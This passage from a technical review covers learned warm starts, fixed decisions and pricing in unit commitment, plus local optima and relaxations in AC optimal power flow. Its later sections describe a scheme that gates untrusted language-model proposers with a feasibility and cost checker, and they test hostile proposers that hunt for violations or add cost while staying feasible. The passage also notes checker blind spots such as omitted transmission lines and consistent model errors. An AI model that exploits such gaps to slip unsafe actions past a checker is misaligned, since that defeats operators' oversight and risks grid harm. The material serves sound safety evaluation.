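Xavier and colleagues observed that on large grids, the solver often finds a strong lower bound quickly, then spends much of its time looking for a schedule whose cost is close to that bound. A good warm start can shorten this search. Yesterday's schedule is of little help, and complete schedules from the most similar training days were only moderately useful. Given five such schedules, the solver obtained a valid start in 92 percent of cases, but the best start cost an average of 0.22 percent more than the final schedule.

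Combining past schedules by majority vote was worse. For each generator and hour, the model chose "on" or "off" by majority among the 50 most similar training days. The solver could not repair any of the resulting schedules. A generator's hours depend on one another through minimum running times and limits on how fast output can change, so taking the most common choice for each hour separately may not produce a valid schedule.

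The version that worked fills in a decision only if about 90 percent of the 50 similar days agree, and leaves the rest to the solver. The solver turned this partial start into a valid one every time. Together with the predicted line limits, this reduced the average time to 53 seconds, 4.3 times faster than the conventional method. The warm start saved time on the larger grids. Adding it cut the time from 194 to 101 seconds on the 6,515-bus grid, but raised it from 17 to 19 seconds on the 2,848-bus grid.

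As with any warm start, a misleading hint wastes time but doesn't weaken the solver's proof. If the solver then reaches its time limit, the operator may get a more expensive schedule than without the hint, but the gap reported with it is still valid.

A model can also suggest which yes-or-no variable the solver should split on next. Hu, Zhao and Yue (2025), in *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization*, trained a graph neural network, which works on nodes and their connections, to rank these variables. On 1,000 test cases, the average time fell from 1.79 to 1.64 seconds. On very easy cases, computing the ranking could take more time than it saved. Changing the order of the splits doesn't affect what the solver proves. However, the speed test also allowed an optional step that fixes variables, so the ranking may not account for the whole speedup, and the guarantee doesn't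 extend to runs that used that step. The test problems, with 50 to 100 generators, were much easier than those of Xavier and colleagues, so the two speedups are hard to compare.

### Fixing decisions in advance

The fastest method of Xavier and colleagues removes decisions from the problem. For each generator and hour, it may set the decision to "on", to "off", or to whatever the solver chooses for the next hour. It does this with support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate two groups of examples with a plane. It first tests each classifier on held-out training days and discards any that make too many mistakes. The remaining predictions eliminated 94 percent of the on-off variables, and 99.8 percent of these predictions matched the schedule the solver found without them. The average solution time fell to 22 seconds.

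Fixing decisions *restricts* the problem. If $z_{\text{fixed}}$ is the minimum cost after the decisions are fixed, the solver proves a bound $L_{\text{fixed}}\le z_{\text{fixed}}$. But the full problem's minimum cost, $z_{\text{full}}$, can be lower than both, so this bound doesn't measure how much the fixed decisions add to the cost. In the example, if the model fixes A as off, the solver returns the B schedule and correctly reports a gap of zero, although a schedule that is $10 cheaper exists. If demand were 180 megawatts, the solver would find no valid schedule, because B and C can supply only 170, and the same mistake would be easy to notice.

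Both kinds of error occurred when Xavier and colleagues removed the safeguards. Without the test on held-out days, 76 percent of the cases had no valid schedule left. Among the others, the worst optimality gap was 0.63 percent, even though the solver had a tolerance of 0.1 percent for the restricted problem. With the recommended version, every case remained solvable and the worst gap was 0.08 percent. This is strong evidence for days like those in the test, but a few hundred cases without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of around 1 percent. At that rate, an operator who schedules every day would have three or four failures a year and wouldn't notice those that only raised the cost.

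Xavier and colleagues also changed the test days so that costs were 5 percent higher on average, peak demand was 3 percent higher, and occasional outliers fell outside the training range.

| Learned step | Average time | Speedup | Speedup on changed days | What the reported gap covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 227 s | 1 | 1 | full problem |
| Line limits | 80 s | 2.8 | 2.5 | full problem, after all limits are checked |
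| Line limits and warm start | 53 s | 4.3 | 3.6 | full problem, after all limits are checked |
| Line limits and fixed decisions | 22 s | 10.2 | 8.6 | restricted problem only |

The times in the table are for the original test days. On the changed days, the methods that keep the guarantee lost only speed. With fixed decisions, about 5 percent of the schedules for one grid missed the tolerance, and the worst had a gap of 0.13 percent. That loss is small, but the change was moderate. None of the tests included a generator or line that was missing during training.

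An operator can restore the guarantee by computing a lower bound for the full problem, but a quick bound may be too weak. In the example, the fractional solution gives a bound of $2,083, so the B schedule would fail any tolerance below about 8 percent. A tight bound takes time to compute. The same experiments included two hypothetical predictors that were given the on-off decisions of a near-optimal schedule. The solver needed 3.7 seconds when the predictor fixed those decisions and 46 seconds when it supplied them only as a warm start. Most of the difference is probably the time needed to prove that no schedule is much cheaper.

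Fixing is therefore less useful if the operator insists on proof. Solving the restricted problem and then using its answer to warm-start the full one would take roughly 68 seconds (22 plus 46), longer than the 53 seconds with the learned warm start. But the operator could run the two in parallel, have a provisional schedule after 22 seconds, and publish it only once the bound for the full problem confirms it.

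Some recent models predict the complete schedule. In *Towards Systematic Generalization for Power Grid Optimization Problems*, Memon, Li and colleagues (2026) train one network on both unit commitment and AC optimal power flow. The network is meant to work on grids it has not seen, so it would not need retraining whenever the equipment changes. For unit commitment, it predicts whether each generator runs and how much it produces. Training penalizes predictions that deviate from the solver's schedule or break a physical limit, such as how fast a generator can change its output. The penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the prediction needs a separate check of every constraint and a lower bound on cost, unless it serves only as another warm start.

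### Payments under near-equal schedules

In the three-generator example, a tolerance of 0.5 percent permits both schedules. Their costs differ by only $10, but the payments differ much more. Markets usually set the price at the cost of one more megawatt-hour from the generators that are running. With A running, the price is $10 and C makes a profit of $250. With B running, the price is $20.10 and C makes a profit of $755.

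A can't recover its start-up cost at a price of $10, because it receives $1,000 for its energy and has costs of $2,000. The operator therefore adds a *make-whole payment* of $1,000, which covers the costs that a scheduled generator can't recover from the market price. Including this payment, consumers pay $2,500 with A and $3,015 with B. Of the extra $515, $505 goes to C and $10 pays for the less efficient schedule.

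A warm start can determine which schedule the solver returns. If the solver starts from schedule B with a bound of $2,249, it can stop immediately and return B, which is within the tolerance, but if it starts from A, it returns A. The solver would find both schedules in a problem this small, but on a large grid it often stops before finding the cheaper one. In every case tested by Xavier and colleagues, the best warm starts, once the solver had completed them, were already as good as the final schedule, so the hint largely determined which near-optimal schedule the solver returned. The predicted line limits can also affect the choice, because even a redundant limit changes the path of the search.

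With economic dispatch, several prices can fit a single schedule, but here the price changes because a different generator is running. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) identified the problem in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*, when markets were beginning to replace monopoly utilities. Their case study used 17 generators and demand data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. They used Lagrangian relaxation, an older method that puts a price on each shared requirement, schedules each generator separately against those prices, and then repairs the result. Variations that had a negligible effect on total cost significantly changed the profits of individual generators. A utility that owns all its plants can ignore these shifts because they cancel out in its accounts.

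Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (2008), repeated the study with 276 generators and their actual offers to the operator of the New England market. They first used a simplified model without a transmission network. Eleven schedules from Lagrangian relaxation cost between 0.5 and 1.8 percent more than the optimum of $8.07 million. Depending on the schedule, 109 to 141 generators earned a different surplus than under the optimal one. Even with make-whole payments, each of these schedules changed at least one generator's surplus for the day by more than $23,000.

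Branch and bound came much closer to the optimum, but prices could still change. The first schedule it found in the simplified model cost only $398 more than the optimal one, yet the reported price for one hour was $114.95 instead of $59.72. The $114.95 figure may be unreliable, because the paper also reports that, with make-whole payments, no generator's surplus changed by more than 2 cents per megawatt-hour, which doesn't fit a price jump of this size.

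The complete market model, which includes the network and buyers' bids, gives more informative results. The solver found 38 schedules on its way to the optimum. A smaller optimality gap didn't reliably bring payments closer to their optimal values. The 17th schedule had a gap of 0.13 percent, and the average generator's surplus was off by 4 cents per megawatt-hour. The next four schedules had smaller gaps but average deviations of 17 to 20 cents. The 34th schedule fell $111, or 0.001 percent, short of the optimal total surplus of $10.9 million, but its prices differed from optimal prices by 1.35 percent on average and by as much as 4.6 percent in some hours. If the day's energy bill was about $17 million, as in the simplified model, a change of 1.35 percent would move roughly $230,000 between buyers and generators.

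The 0.1 percent tolerance that Xavier and colleagues used would admit the last 21 of those 38 schedules. A tighter tolerance reduces the wasted cost, but these results don't guarantee stable payments unless the solver reaches the exact optimum. Sioshansi and Tignor later found that flexible generators can be the most exposed. These plants often run for only part of the day, so a small change in the schedule can remove most of their income.

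### A pricing rule that depends less on the schedule

Eldridge and colleagues argue that much of this instability comes from the pricing rule. The usual rule fixes the on-off decisions at the values in the chosen schedule and then calculates prices, so a different schedule can produce different prices. Their alternative calculates prices from the version of the problem that allows fractional decisions, so the prices don't depend on which schedule the solver returned.

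In the example, A supplies one more megawatt-hour in the fractional problem at a cost of $10 plus a 120th of its start-up cost, or $18.33. C then earns $667 whether A or B runs. The make-whole payment is $167 for A or $177 for B, and consumers pay about $2,917 or $2,927. A hint that changes the schedule now shifts only $10, which is the difference in cost. Eldridge and colleagues prove a limit on how much money the choice between near-optimal schedules can redistribute under such rules, and show that a tighter fractional version of the problem can make this limit small.

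In this example, stability raises what consumers pay above the $2,500 they would pay for the A schedule under the usual rule. The operator also can't always make the fractional problem closely match the real one, because of complications such as start-up costs that depend on how long a plant has been off. MISO's pricing rule partly follows this approach but lets offline generators influence the price only in narrow circumstances. Until markets adopt the approach more fully, the choice between near-equal schedules will continue to affect what participants earn.

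### What a learned hint adds

Conventional solvers created this problem long before anyone gave them learned hints. All the payment figures from New England come from solvers without learning, and those solvers' choices can be hard to defend. Two generators there submitted identical offers and both ran in the optimal schedule, but the solver treated them differently in each of the five slightly worse schedules from the simplified model. The reported averages imply that one ran in four of those schedules and the other in only one.

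A learned hint can turn such an accident into a consistent bias. A majority vote over those five schedules would always select the same generator over its twin. Requiring 90 percent agreement would leave both decisions to the solver, which is one reason to prefer the more cautious hint. But the higher threshold doesn't help if the solver that produced the training data consistently picks one of two equal generators, perhaps because it comes first in the data file. The model would then learn that bias as if it were a fact about the grid. If the operator later changed its solver but kept training on old schedules, the bias could persist. It could even grow stronger if schedules produced with hints were used to train the next model.

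Owners may try to exploit a predictable preference. Johnson and colleagues had already warned that owners might misstate their generators' costs or technical limits to influence which schedule an ordinary solver found. The classifiers of Xavier and colleagues use each generator's average production cost as an input, so an owner could look for an offer just low enough to get its plant fixed as "on". With a warm start, the tolerance caps the extra production cost from such manipulation as long as the solver finishes in time, though the effect on payments can be much larger. With fixed decisions, the extra production cost has no cap unless the operator also computes a bound for the full problem.

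Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018), in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, note that a generator could legally challenge the operator's schedule as arbitrary if a cheaper one would have given it a higher profit. They knew of no legal proceeding where anyone had argued this, possibly because generators rarely find out what they would have earned under the optimal schedule. If a learned model consistently favored some generators, that would be easier to document than a solver's scattered choices.

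An operator can check for bias in the hint by solving a sample of past days with and without it and comparing each generator's profit. Gains and losses that roughly cancel out over many days suggest ordinary solver noise, whereas a generator that gains on most days suggests bias. Swapping the labels of two identical generators is a more direct test, because the hint should then switch its recommendation between them only if it depends on something other than their offers and physical characteristics.

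## AC optimal power flow: learned starting points and local optima

In economic dispatch and unit commitment, a bad warm start can waste time, but the solver still proves how close its answer is to the cheapest one. Dada and Lawrence write that methods that pass a prediction to a solver typically guarantee a feasible and optimal solution because of the solver step. The guarantee is weaker for AC optimal power flow with the full alternating-current equations, because the solver may stop at a local optimum or find no answer.

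### What an interior-point solver confirms

The usual solvers for this problem are interior-point methods, which add to the cost a penalty that rises steeply as any quantity approaches its limit. The solver moves step by step toward a point where cost and penalty balance, then weakens the penalty and repeats, so the point can settle close to the limits that constrain the solution. It stops when the power flow equations and limits hold and no permitted direction lowers the cost, each to within a numerical tolerance.

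In a linear program, these conditions imply that no cheaper schedule exists anywhere, and the solver's prices provide a proof. In a nonconvex problem, they describe only the area around the answer. The stopping test therefore checks feasibility and local optimality, but doesn't limit how much more the answer costs than the cheapest one. If the solver's steps diverge or it reaches its iteration limit before passing the test, it has no acceptable answer to return, even though one may exist.

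### Two optima on a two-bus grid

*Local Solutions of the Optimal Power Flow Problem* (Bukhsh et al., 2013) describes small grids with several local optima. One has a single generator connected by a single line to a single load. The load draws 350 megawatts and feeds 350 megavars of reactive power back into the grid. Reactive power flows back and forth without delivering energy, but it affects voltages. Generation costs $2 per megawatt-hour, and the voltage at each end of the line must stay within 5 percent of its nominal value.

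This grid is small enough to solve by hand. Let $u$ be the squared voltage at the load, $g$ the squared voltage at the generator and $\ell$ the squared current, all in the scaled units that engineers use, in which nominal voltage is 1. With the line's resistance of 0.04 and reactance of 0.2, the equations reduce to

$$\ell=\frac{24.5}{u},\qquad g=u-1.12+0.0416\,\ell,\qquad \text{cost}=700+8\,\ell .$$

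Of the hourly cost, $700 pays for the energy the load uses, and the rest pays for the energy that heats the line. A higher voltage at the load reduces the current and the cost, so the cheapest solution has the load voltage at its upper limit of 1.05 and costs $877.78 an hour.

Load voltages between about 0.976 and 1.034 would push the generator's voltage slightly below its limit of 0.95, so the permitted operating points form two separate pieces. The cheapest point in the lower piece, at 0.976, costs $905.73. This is 3.2 percent more than the cheapest point in the upper piece, because the line loses an extra 14 megawatts as heat. It is a local optimum because any small increase in the load's voltage would break the generator's limit.

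A solver that took only small, permitted steps would stop at 0.976 if it started at 0.96, and at 1.05 if it started at 1.04. Real interior-point solvers can pass through forbidden points, so their behaviour is harder to predict. A network that learned from solutions in the lower piece could keep sending the solver back there. If the training data contained both solutions for similar loads, a network trained to minimize its average squared error might predict a value in between, such as 1.01, which is not allowed.

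### Lower bounds from convex relaxations

To reject the $905.73 solution, a checker needs a lower bound on the cost of every permitted operating point. A *convex relaxation* provides one, as the fractional linear program does in unit commitment. It enlarges the permitted set into a convex set, so every local optimum of the enlarged problem is also a global optimum of that problem.

For the two-bus grid, it is enough to relax $\ell=24.5/u$ to $\ell\ge 24.5/u$, which lets the line carry more current than the power on it requires. The relaxed problem also has a minimum of $877.78, which proves that the better solution is the cheapest possible. A checker with a 1 percent tolerance would reject the other solution.

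Lowering the load's upper voltage limit from 1.05 to 1.03 makes the same relaxation too loose. The upper piece disappears, and $905.73 becomes the true minimum. But the relaxation still allows a load voltage of 1.03, with a little fictitious current to lift the generator's voltage to 0.95, and its minimum is $884.92. The best possible solution is 2.4 percent above this bound, so the checker rejects it. The checker is still sound, but the operator cannot tell whether the solution is poor or the bound is loose.

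The same uncertainty arises on larger grids. *Emulating AC OPF solvers for Obtaining Sub-second Feasible, Near-Optimal Solutions* (Baker, 2020) describes an early experiment with a similar relaxation. On average, the relaxation's minimum differed from the cost of an interior-point solver's answer by 0.28 percent on a 1,354-bus grid, 2.86 percent on a 30-bus grid and 26.85 percent on a 500-bus grid. If the bound is 26.85 percent below the solver's cost, that cost is 37 percent above the bound, so the answer would fail a check with any useful tolerance. Baker avoided calling the network's cost error an optimality gap because the reference solver might itself have stopped at a local optimum.

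Computing bounds also takes time. On the 1,354-bus grid, solving the relaxation took 34 seconds per case, longer than the 11 to 20 seconds the interior-point solver took to find an answer. A semidefinite relaxation usually gives a tighter bound, but Baker could not solve it for that grid on a laptop. These tests left out line limits, so they provide little evidence of how tight the bounds would be on a congested grid.

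Without a tight bound, an operator can still limit the harm from a bad starting point by also running the solver from its usual start and keeping the cheaper feasible answer. The cost is never higher than it would be from the usual start alone, though both answers may be far from the global optimum. The second run removes the speed advantage unless the operator acts on the first answer while the second run continues.

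### Measured effects of the starting point

The first experiments with learned methods for this problem are now mainly of historical interest, but two of them illustrate how differently researchers can define success. Baker tested the 1,354-bus grid with 500 load patterns, some close to voltage collapse, where the grid can barely sustain its voltages. From a flat start, with every voltage at its nominal value, the solver took 20 seconds on average and succeeded in 59.4 percent of cases. Starting from the solution of an ordinary power flow cut the time to 11 seconds but raised the success rate only to 59.8 percent. (A power flow takes the generators' settings as given and calculates the resulting state of the grid, without optimizing anything.)

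Baker's network imitated the solver's individual steps, and a power flow calculation then completed its answer. The method succeeded in 98 percent of cases and took a quarter of a second. This success rate is not comparable with the solver's, because it counted any case where the power flow found a solution, whereas the solver's answers also had to respect the limits.

*DeepOPF* (2020) describes a stricter pipeline. A network predicts some of the variables, and a power flow calculation supplies the others. A test then checks the result against every limit, but does not check its cost. If the result fails, a conventional solver starts from the prediction. More than 99 percent of the predictions passed, so the solver rarely had to run.

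More recent results give less reason to expect large savings. In October 2025, the first version of *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* compared two uses of a prediction on four grids, with 1,000 cases each: warm-starting IPOPT, a widely used interior-point solver, and *feasibility restoration*, which finds the feasible point closest to the prediction without considering cost. In each pair of figures below, the first is for a network that predicts generator settings and the second is for one that predicts voltages.

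| Grid | IPOPT alone | Warm start, change in time | Restoration, change in time | Restoration, change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.18 s | −44.4% / −38.9% | −16.7% / −22.2% | +12.7% / +0.6% |
| 118 buses | 0.32 s | +3.0% / +3.0% | −15.6% / +9.4% | +28.4% / +4.0% |
| 300 buses | 1.25 s | −4.8% / −6.4% | −26.4% / −21.6% | +47.2% / +9.1% |
| 793 buses | 3.34 s | +3.9% / −3.0% | −8.7% / −7.5% | +185% / +84% |

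Warm starts helped a lot on the smallest grid and made almost no difference on the others. One likely reason is that good solutions usually lie on several of the limits, but an interior-point solver first moves its starting point away from the limits, which discards part of the prediction.

On three of the grids, the warm-started runs found solutions that cost the same on average as those from ordinary runs. On the 300-bus grid their solutions cost up to 0.8 percent less, but only after the researchers relaxed a constraint, which made the problem easier. Local optima therefore seem to cause little trouble on these benchmark grids, although a few bad cases might not show up in the averages.

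Restoration carries a greater risk. Its answers satisfy every limit, so they would pass any feasibility test, but on the largest grid they cost up to 185 percent more than IPOPT's. Even a loose lower bound would reveal an error of that size. For example, if the bound were 27 percent below the true minimum, such an answer would cost almost four times the bound.

The same work uses a verification tool to bound in advance the violations that a network could cause over a range of loads. In the revised version, training against these bounds lowered the proven limit on the worst voltage violation on the 793-bus grid from 53 times nominal voltage to 0.35 times. But the largest violation in the test cases rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The training mainly improved what the tool could prove, and 0.35 is still far too high for an operator to skip checking each case.

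These verified networks predict voltages, from which the researchers calculate everything else. The voltages match the grid's total load closely, but on large grids they don't match the load at each bus. A prediction can therefore respect every limit while solving the problem for slightly different loads. The warm-start experiment used only networks trained without the worst-case penalty, so it doesn't show how well warm starts and the penalty work together. Restoration was tested with the penalty in one case, on the 793-bus grid, where the voltage network with the penalty reduced the excess cost from 84 to 41 percent.

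Dada and Lawrence found a similar mismatch in DeepOPF-V. On a 118-bus grid, the load implied by the model's predicted voltages differed from the true load by an average of 16 percent per bus, and the implied active outputs violated generator limits at a rate of 22 percent. Their own network, OPFormer-V, reduced the load error to 4 percent, but its violation rate was still 16 percent. Plain linear regression predicted the voltages on this grid better than DeepOPF-V and almost as well as OPFormer-V. They did not test warm starts, but any such test should probably include a linear model for comparison, because it might provide an equally good start with much less training.

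### When recovery fails

*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve learned methods for this problem. One of them follows the DeepOPF pipeline, which makes a prediction, runs a power flow, tests the result against the limits, and calls a solver if the test fails. In this implementation, none of the predictions passed the test on any of the three grids, so the solver ran every time. It found a feasible answer for every case on the 30-bus and 118-bus grids, but failed on 108 of the 1,000 cases on the 300-bus grid.

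When the solver fails, the pipeline returns the original power-flow result, even though that result has already failed the limit test. The test can trigger a recovery attempt, but it can't stop the pipeline from returning a rejected answer, so it no longer acts as a checker. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because researchers get an answer to score in every case. In a control room, it would mean using settings that the software had already found to break the limits.

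The averages understate how serious these failures are. The benchmark adds up the largest violation of each type of limit. On the 300-bus grid, this total averages 0.686 for the raw predictions and 0.074 after recovery, which Liu and colleagues rightly call a substantial reduction. The remaining violation is 10.8 percent of the original, the same as the share of cases in which recovery failed. The recovered cases therefore probably have almost no violations, while the other 108 are about as bad as the raw predictions. If so, the most overloaded line in a typical failed case carries about 10 percent more than its rating. The power flow equations hold in these cases, so a real grid given the same settings would experience the overload.

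*DeepOPF* calls a load "not supportable" if the solver can't recover a feasible solution. The 108 failures contradict that rule, because Liu and colleagues kept only load patterns for which IPOPT had already found a feasible solution. All 108 loads were therefore supportable, and the recovery solver failed to find a solution that existed. Proving that a load is not supportable requires a different method, such as a convex relaxation, which enlarges the set of feasible operating points. If the enlarged set is empty for that load, the original problem has no solution either.

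A sound pipeline must apply the same limit test to every answer, including the recovery solver's, and release only those that pass. If recovery fails, it should discard the prediction and run a conventional solver from its usual starting point. If that fails too, it can try a slower continuation method, which solves a series of easier problems that gradually approach the real one. If every attempt fails, it must report that it has no accepted answer. The grid keeps running, so operators need a rehearsed response, such as checking the current settings against the new demand or disconnecting some load.

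On the 300-bus grid, Liu and colleagues measured 1.6 seconds per case with recovery and 14.1 seconds for a conventional solver. Running the conventional solver on the 10.8 percent of cases where recovery failed would raise the pipeline's average to about 3.1 seconds, still well below the conventional solver's, though a failed case would take almost 16. On the two smaller grids, the conventional solver alone was faster than the pipeline, taking 0.07 seconds against 0.23 on 30 buses and 0.43 against 0.56 on 118. Even on the 300-bus grid, the time saved may not come from the network's prediction, because Liu and colleagues don't state that the recovery solver starts from it.

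Another test put the 118-bus grid under much heavier load, with changed operating limits and no retraining. The ordinary neural network's average error in generator output rose from 0.3 to 87 percent. The pipeline with recovery still returned answers with no measurable violations, in about 0.6 seconds per case. That result was almost entirely due to the solver, because the predictions were close to useless under these conditions.

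## Language models as proposers in grid scheduling

Every proposer described so far was trained for one kind of grid problem. A language model needs no such training, because it reads a description of the situation and writes its answer as text. Researchers use language models for scheduling in two ways. In the first, the problem is fixed and the model proposes actions, such as which generators to switch on over the next few hours. A checker can test these actions against limits the operator wrote. In the second, the model turns an operator's request into an optimization problem, and a conventional solver solves it. Here the model writes part of the specification used to check the schedule, so an unsafe schedule can pass.

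### Accepting the first part of a draft

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, propose a method for the first use called Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance. It applies to decisions made step by step, such as charging a battery hour by hour. Their reference method calls a trusted solver at every step, carries out the first action of the solver's plan and discards the rest, which is reliable but slow. In the new method, an untrusted proposer drafts several steps at once. The controller carries out the longest opening run of steps that passes two tests, and calls the solver only if the first step fails.

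The first test is for feasibility. The checker simulates the draft one step at a time and cuts it off at the first step that breaks a constraint. The second test limits the cost. It relies on a small neural network that estimates the remaining cost $\hat V(s)$, meaning what the solver would spend from state $s$ to the end of the day. Suppose the first few steps of a draft cost $g$ and lead from state $s$ to state $s'$. They pass if

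$$g+\hat V(s')\;\le\;\hat V(s)+\tau\,\hat V(s),$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance, and the controller takes the longest beginning that passes.

For example, suppose the estimated remaining cost is $1,000 and the tolerance is 4 percent, or $40. The proposer drafts actions for four hours, all feasible. The first three hours cost $340 and leave an estimated $690 to spend, for a total of $1,030, which passes. All four hours cost $480 and leave an estimated $600, for a total of $1,080, which exceeds the $1,040 limit. The controller carries out the first three hours and requests a new draft. If no part of the draft had passed, the fallback solver would have supplied one action, and the checker would have tested that too.

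### Why feasibility must not depend on the estimate

Zhou and colleagues use a learned model to estimate cost, but they test feasibility with the exact equations of the simulated system. A learned model could do both, which would be simpler, but its errors could let unsafe actions through. Suppose a house may draw at most 10 kilowatts from the grid, and a learned model predicts the draw to within 0.2 kilowatts. An action that draws 10.1 kilowatts might get a prediction of 9.95 and pass. Lowering the threshold to 9.8 would rule this out only if the error could never exceed 0.2, and for a learned model that figure usually comes from past data, which doesn't guarantee it. The safety proof relies on the controller carrying out only actions that pass the exact test, so a poor cost estimate cannot cause a violation, although it can waste money.

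The guarantee on cost is weaker. Let $J$ be the cost of a whole run and $J_F$ the cost of calling the solver at every step. If the controller accepts $n$ drafts, in whole or in part, starting from states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, then

$$J-J_F\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau V(s_i)+(2+\tau)\,\epsilon\,n+\sum_j\rho_j .$$

Here $V$ is the true remaining cost under the solver, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in its estimate at the start or end of an accepted part. The terms $\rho_j$ cover any extra cost of the fallback's actions. The proof sums the acceptance test over the run. Each accepted part can cost at most the drop in remaining cost, plus the tolerance and the estimation errors at its two ends. The drops sum to what the solver would have spent, so only the tolerances and errors remain. In the example, if the estimates could be off by $50, the three accepted hours could increase the cost by up to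 $140, with $40 from the tolerance and $50 from the error at each end.

Zhou and colleagues call this bound a certificate, but the checker has to assume a value for $\epsilon$, whereas anyone can recompute the bound in economic dispatch from the dual prices. The trusted base therefore includes a learned component here, though only for the cost guarantee.

To estimate $\epsilon$, Zhou and colleagues used conformal calibration, which compares past predictions with outcomes and widens an error band until it covers a chosen share of them. They calibrated on 408 states for each of two test problems, aiming for 90 percent coverage, and the bands covered 90.0 and 91.7 percent of new states. A guarantee for a whole run requires much higher coverage, because the estimate must be within the band at every state where an accepted part starts or ends. For 90 percent confidence over 24 steps, their theorem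 allows a failure rate of only 0.4 percent per state, but the reported bands fail about 8 to 10 percent of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the calibration states resemble the states that occur in use. The calibration states came from runs in which the solver chose every action. In use, the proposer influences which states occur, so it could lead the system into states where the estimate is poor. The feasibility guarantee does not depend on this assumption.

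### Six models and a battery

The main test problem is scheduling a household battery with a 24-step horizon. Zhou and colleagues gave six language models the battery's charge, its limits, and a forecast of demand, solar output and prices. Three were Qwen3 models from Alibaba and three were Gemma 4 models from Google, none trained for the task. Each model drafted four steps at a time. The table compares carrying out the drafts directly with running them through the checker first, using 50 simulated runs per model and a tolerance of 8 percent. Excess cost is relative to calling the solver at every step.

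| Model | Excess cost, direct | Runs with a violation, direct | Excess cost, checked | Runs with a violation, checked | Solver calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3% | 0% | 6.1% | 0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.9% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36.2% | 0% | 9.4% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20,000% | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 53.4% |
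| Gemma-4-12B | 2,038% | 98% | 3.2% | 0% | 66.7% |

The very high direct costs of the last two models presumably include penalties for broken limits. With the checker, these models caused no violations and had some of the lowest excess costs. Gemma-4-E4B saved the fewest solver calls, so its low excess cost is partly due to how often the solver took over.

Model size did not predict how many solver calls a model saved. Zhou and colleagues found that the average length of the accepted parts of a model's proposals predicted this number perfectly, but that is nearly true by definition, since each accepted step replaces a solver call.

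In a separate comparison using drafts from a simple forecast, carrying out every feasible step cost 44.5 percent more than the reference. Adding the learned cost test cut the excess to 0.63 percent and still avoided 60 percent of solver calls. A stricter version, which allows for the calibrated error band at both ends, had an average excess of 0.02 percent but avoided only 37 percent of calls.

The reference is not the cheapest possible plan. On 18 days from a season outside its training data, a small learned proposer combined with the checker cost 13.7 percent less than the reference on average, and was cheaper on 15 of those days. The bound therefore limits how much worse the method can be than the solver's usual routine, but doesn't measure its distance from the optimum.

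### Unit commitment with a language model

Speed matters more in unit commitment, where each solver call takes seconds. In a simulated problem with 48 steps, Qwen3-8B proposed which generators to switch at each step. Over 50 runs, the average speedup was 2.96 times and the average excess cost was 2.1 percent, but total computing time fell by a factor of only 2.02. The average speedup counts every run equally, so a few short runs with large gains can raise it. For example, if one run shrinks from 10 minutes to 2 and another from 90 to 60, the average speedup is 3.25 times, but total time falls by a factor of only 1.6. For an operator who pays for computing time, the 2.02 figure is the relevant one.

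The excess cost also varied, exceeding about 7 percent in 5 percent of runs and reaching 15.5 percent in the worst run. The theoretical bound allows far more. The controller accepted about six drafts per run, at a tolerance of 15 percent. If the remaining cost at the start of each draft was half the total on average, the tolerances alone would permit an excess of about 47 percent.

Most of the speedup doesn't require a language model. Zhou and colleagues also tested a rule that proposes leaving every generator as it is. It was 1.79 times faster than the reference, with an excess cost of 1.5 percent. They first compared the rule at a tolerance of 4 percent with the language model at 15 percent. At equal tolerances, the total speedups for the rule and the language model were 1.79 and 1.85 times at 4 percent, 1.78 and 2.03 at 8 percent, and 1.79 and 2.02 at 15 percent. The language model's speedup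 was therefore 3 to 14 percent higher than the rule's.

Using the same proposals as warm starts slowed the process to 0.91 times the reference speed, because the solver still had to run at every step. A controller that re-solves only when conditions deviate from its plan ran at 1.07 times the reference speed. In the battery test, Zhou and colleagues built that controller's plan from one solver call per step, so it could not save any calls. A controller that reused the later steps of a single solver plan would be a harder baseline to beat, and an operator could build one without a learned proposer.

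The work is a preprint, and all its results come from simulation. The savings depend on how often the operator would otherwise call the solver. A day-ahead market that solves unit commitment a few times a day has far fewer calls to skip than a controller that solves it at every step.

### Hostile proposals and the meaning of zero violations

Zhou and colleagues also wrote proposers designed to cause harm. One had access to the checker, the cost estimate and the system's equations, and searched at every step for the most severe violation. Its proposals broke a limit in every run of both the battery and the unit-commitment problem when carried out directly, but in no run when the checker was used. The checker rejected every proposal, so the solver ran at every step and the speed advantage disappeared.

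Other attackers stayed within the limits and tried to raise the cost. On the battery, a proposer that always tried to charge caused an excess cost of 11.9 percent. A neural network trained to find expensive but feasible drafts caused only 1.4 percent, and the method still saved a third of solver calls. In unit commitment, an attacker with no limit on how much cost it could add pushed every accepted part beyond its nominal cost allowance but caused no violations. The feasibility guarantee held against every attacker tested.

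"Zero violations" covers only the constraints in the checker's model. The unit-commitment prompt describes generators and demand but no transmission lines. If the checker's model also leaves out the lines, a run without violations could still overload one. The model's numbers can also be wrong. In a battery test, Zhou and colleagues added random errors of up to 20 percent of the state range to the checker's predictions of the next state. They found no violations, but the share of solver calls saved fell from 63.5 to 44.5 percent. This is encouraging for random errors, but the test did not cover consistent errors, such as a line rating that is always too high, which a hostile proposer could exploit.

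The guarantee also assumes that the fallback can find a feasible action in every state the system might reach. Suppose a draft switches off a generator that must then stay off for six hours. Every hour of the draft meets demand and passes the test, but two hours after the draft ends, demand rises above what the other generators can supply, and the solver has no feasible action. To prevent this, the checker would have to confirm that a feasible continuation exists before accepting a draft, as shields and safety filters do for aircraft and other machines.

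Real demand can also differ from the forecast by the third or fourth hour of a draft schedule. The feasibility check took less than a millisecond in the unit-commitment test, so an operator could repeat it with current data before each step.

### A correct solution to the wrong problem

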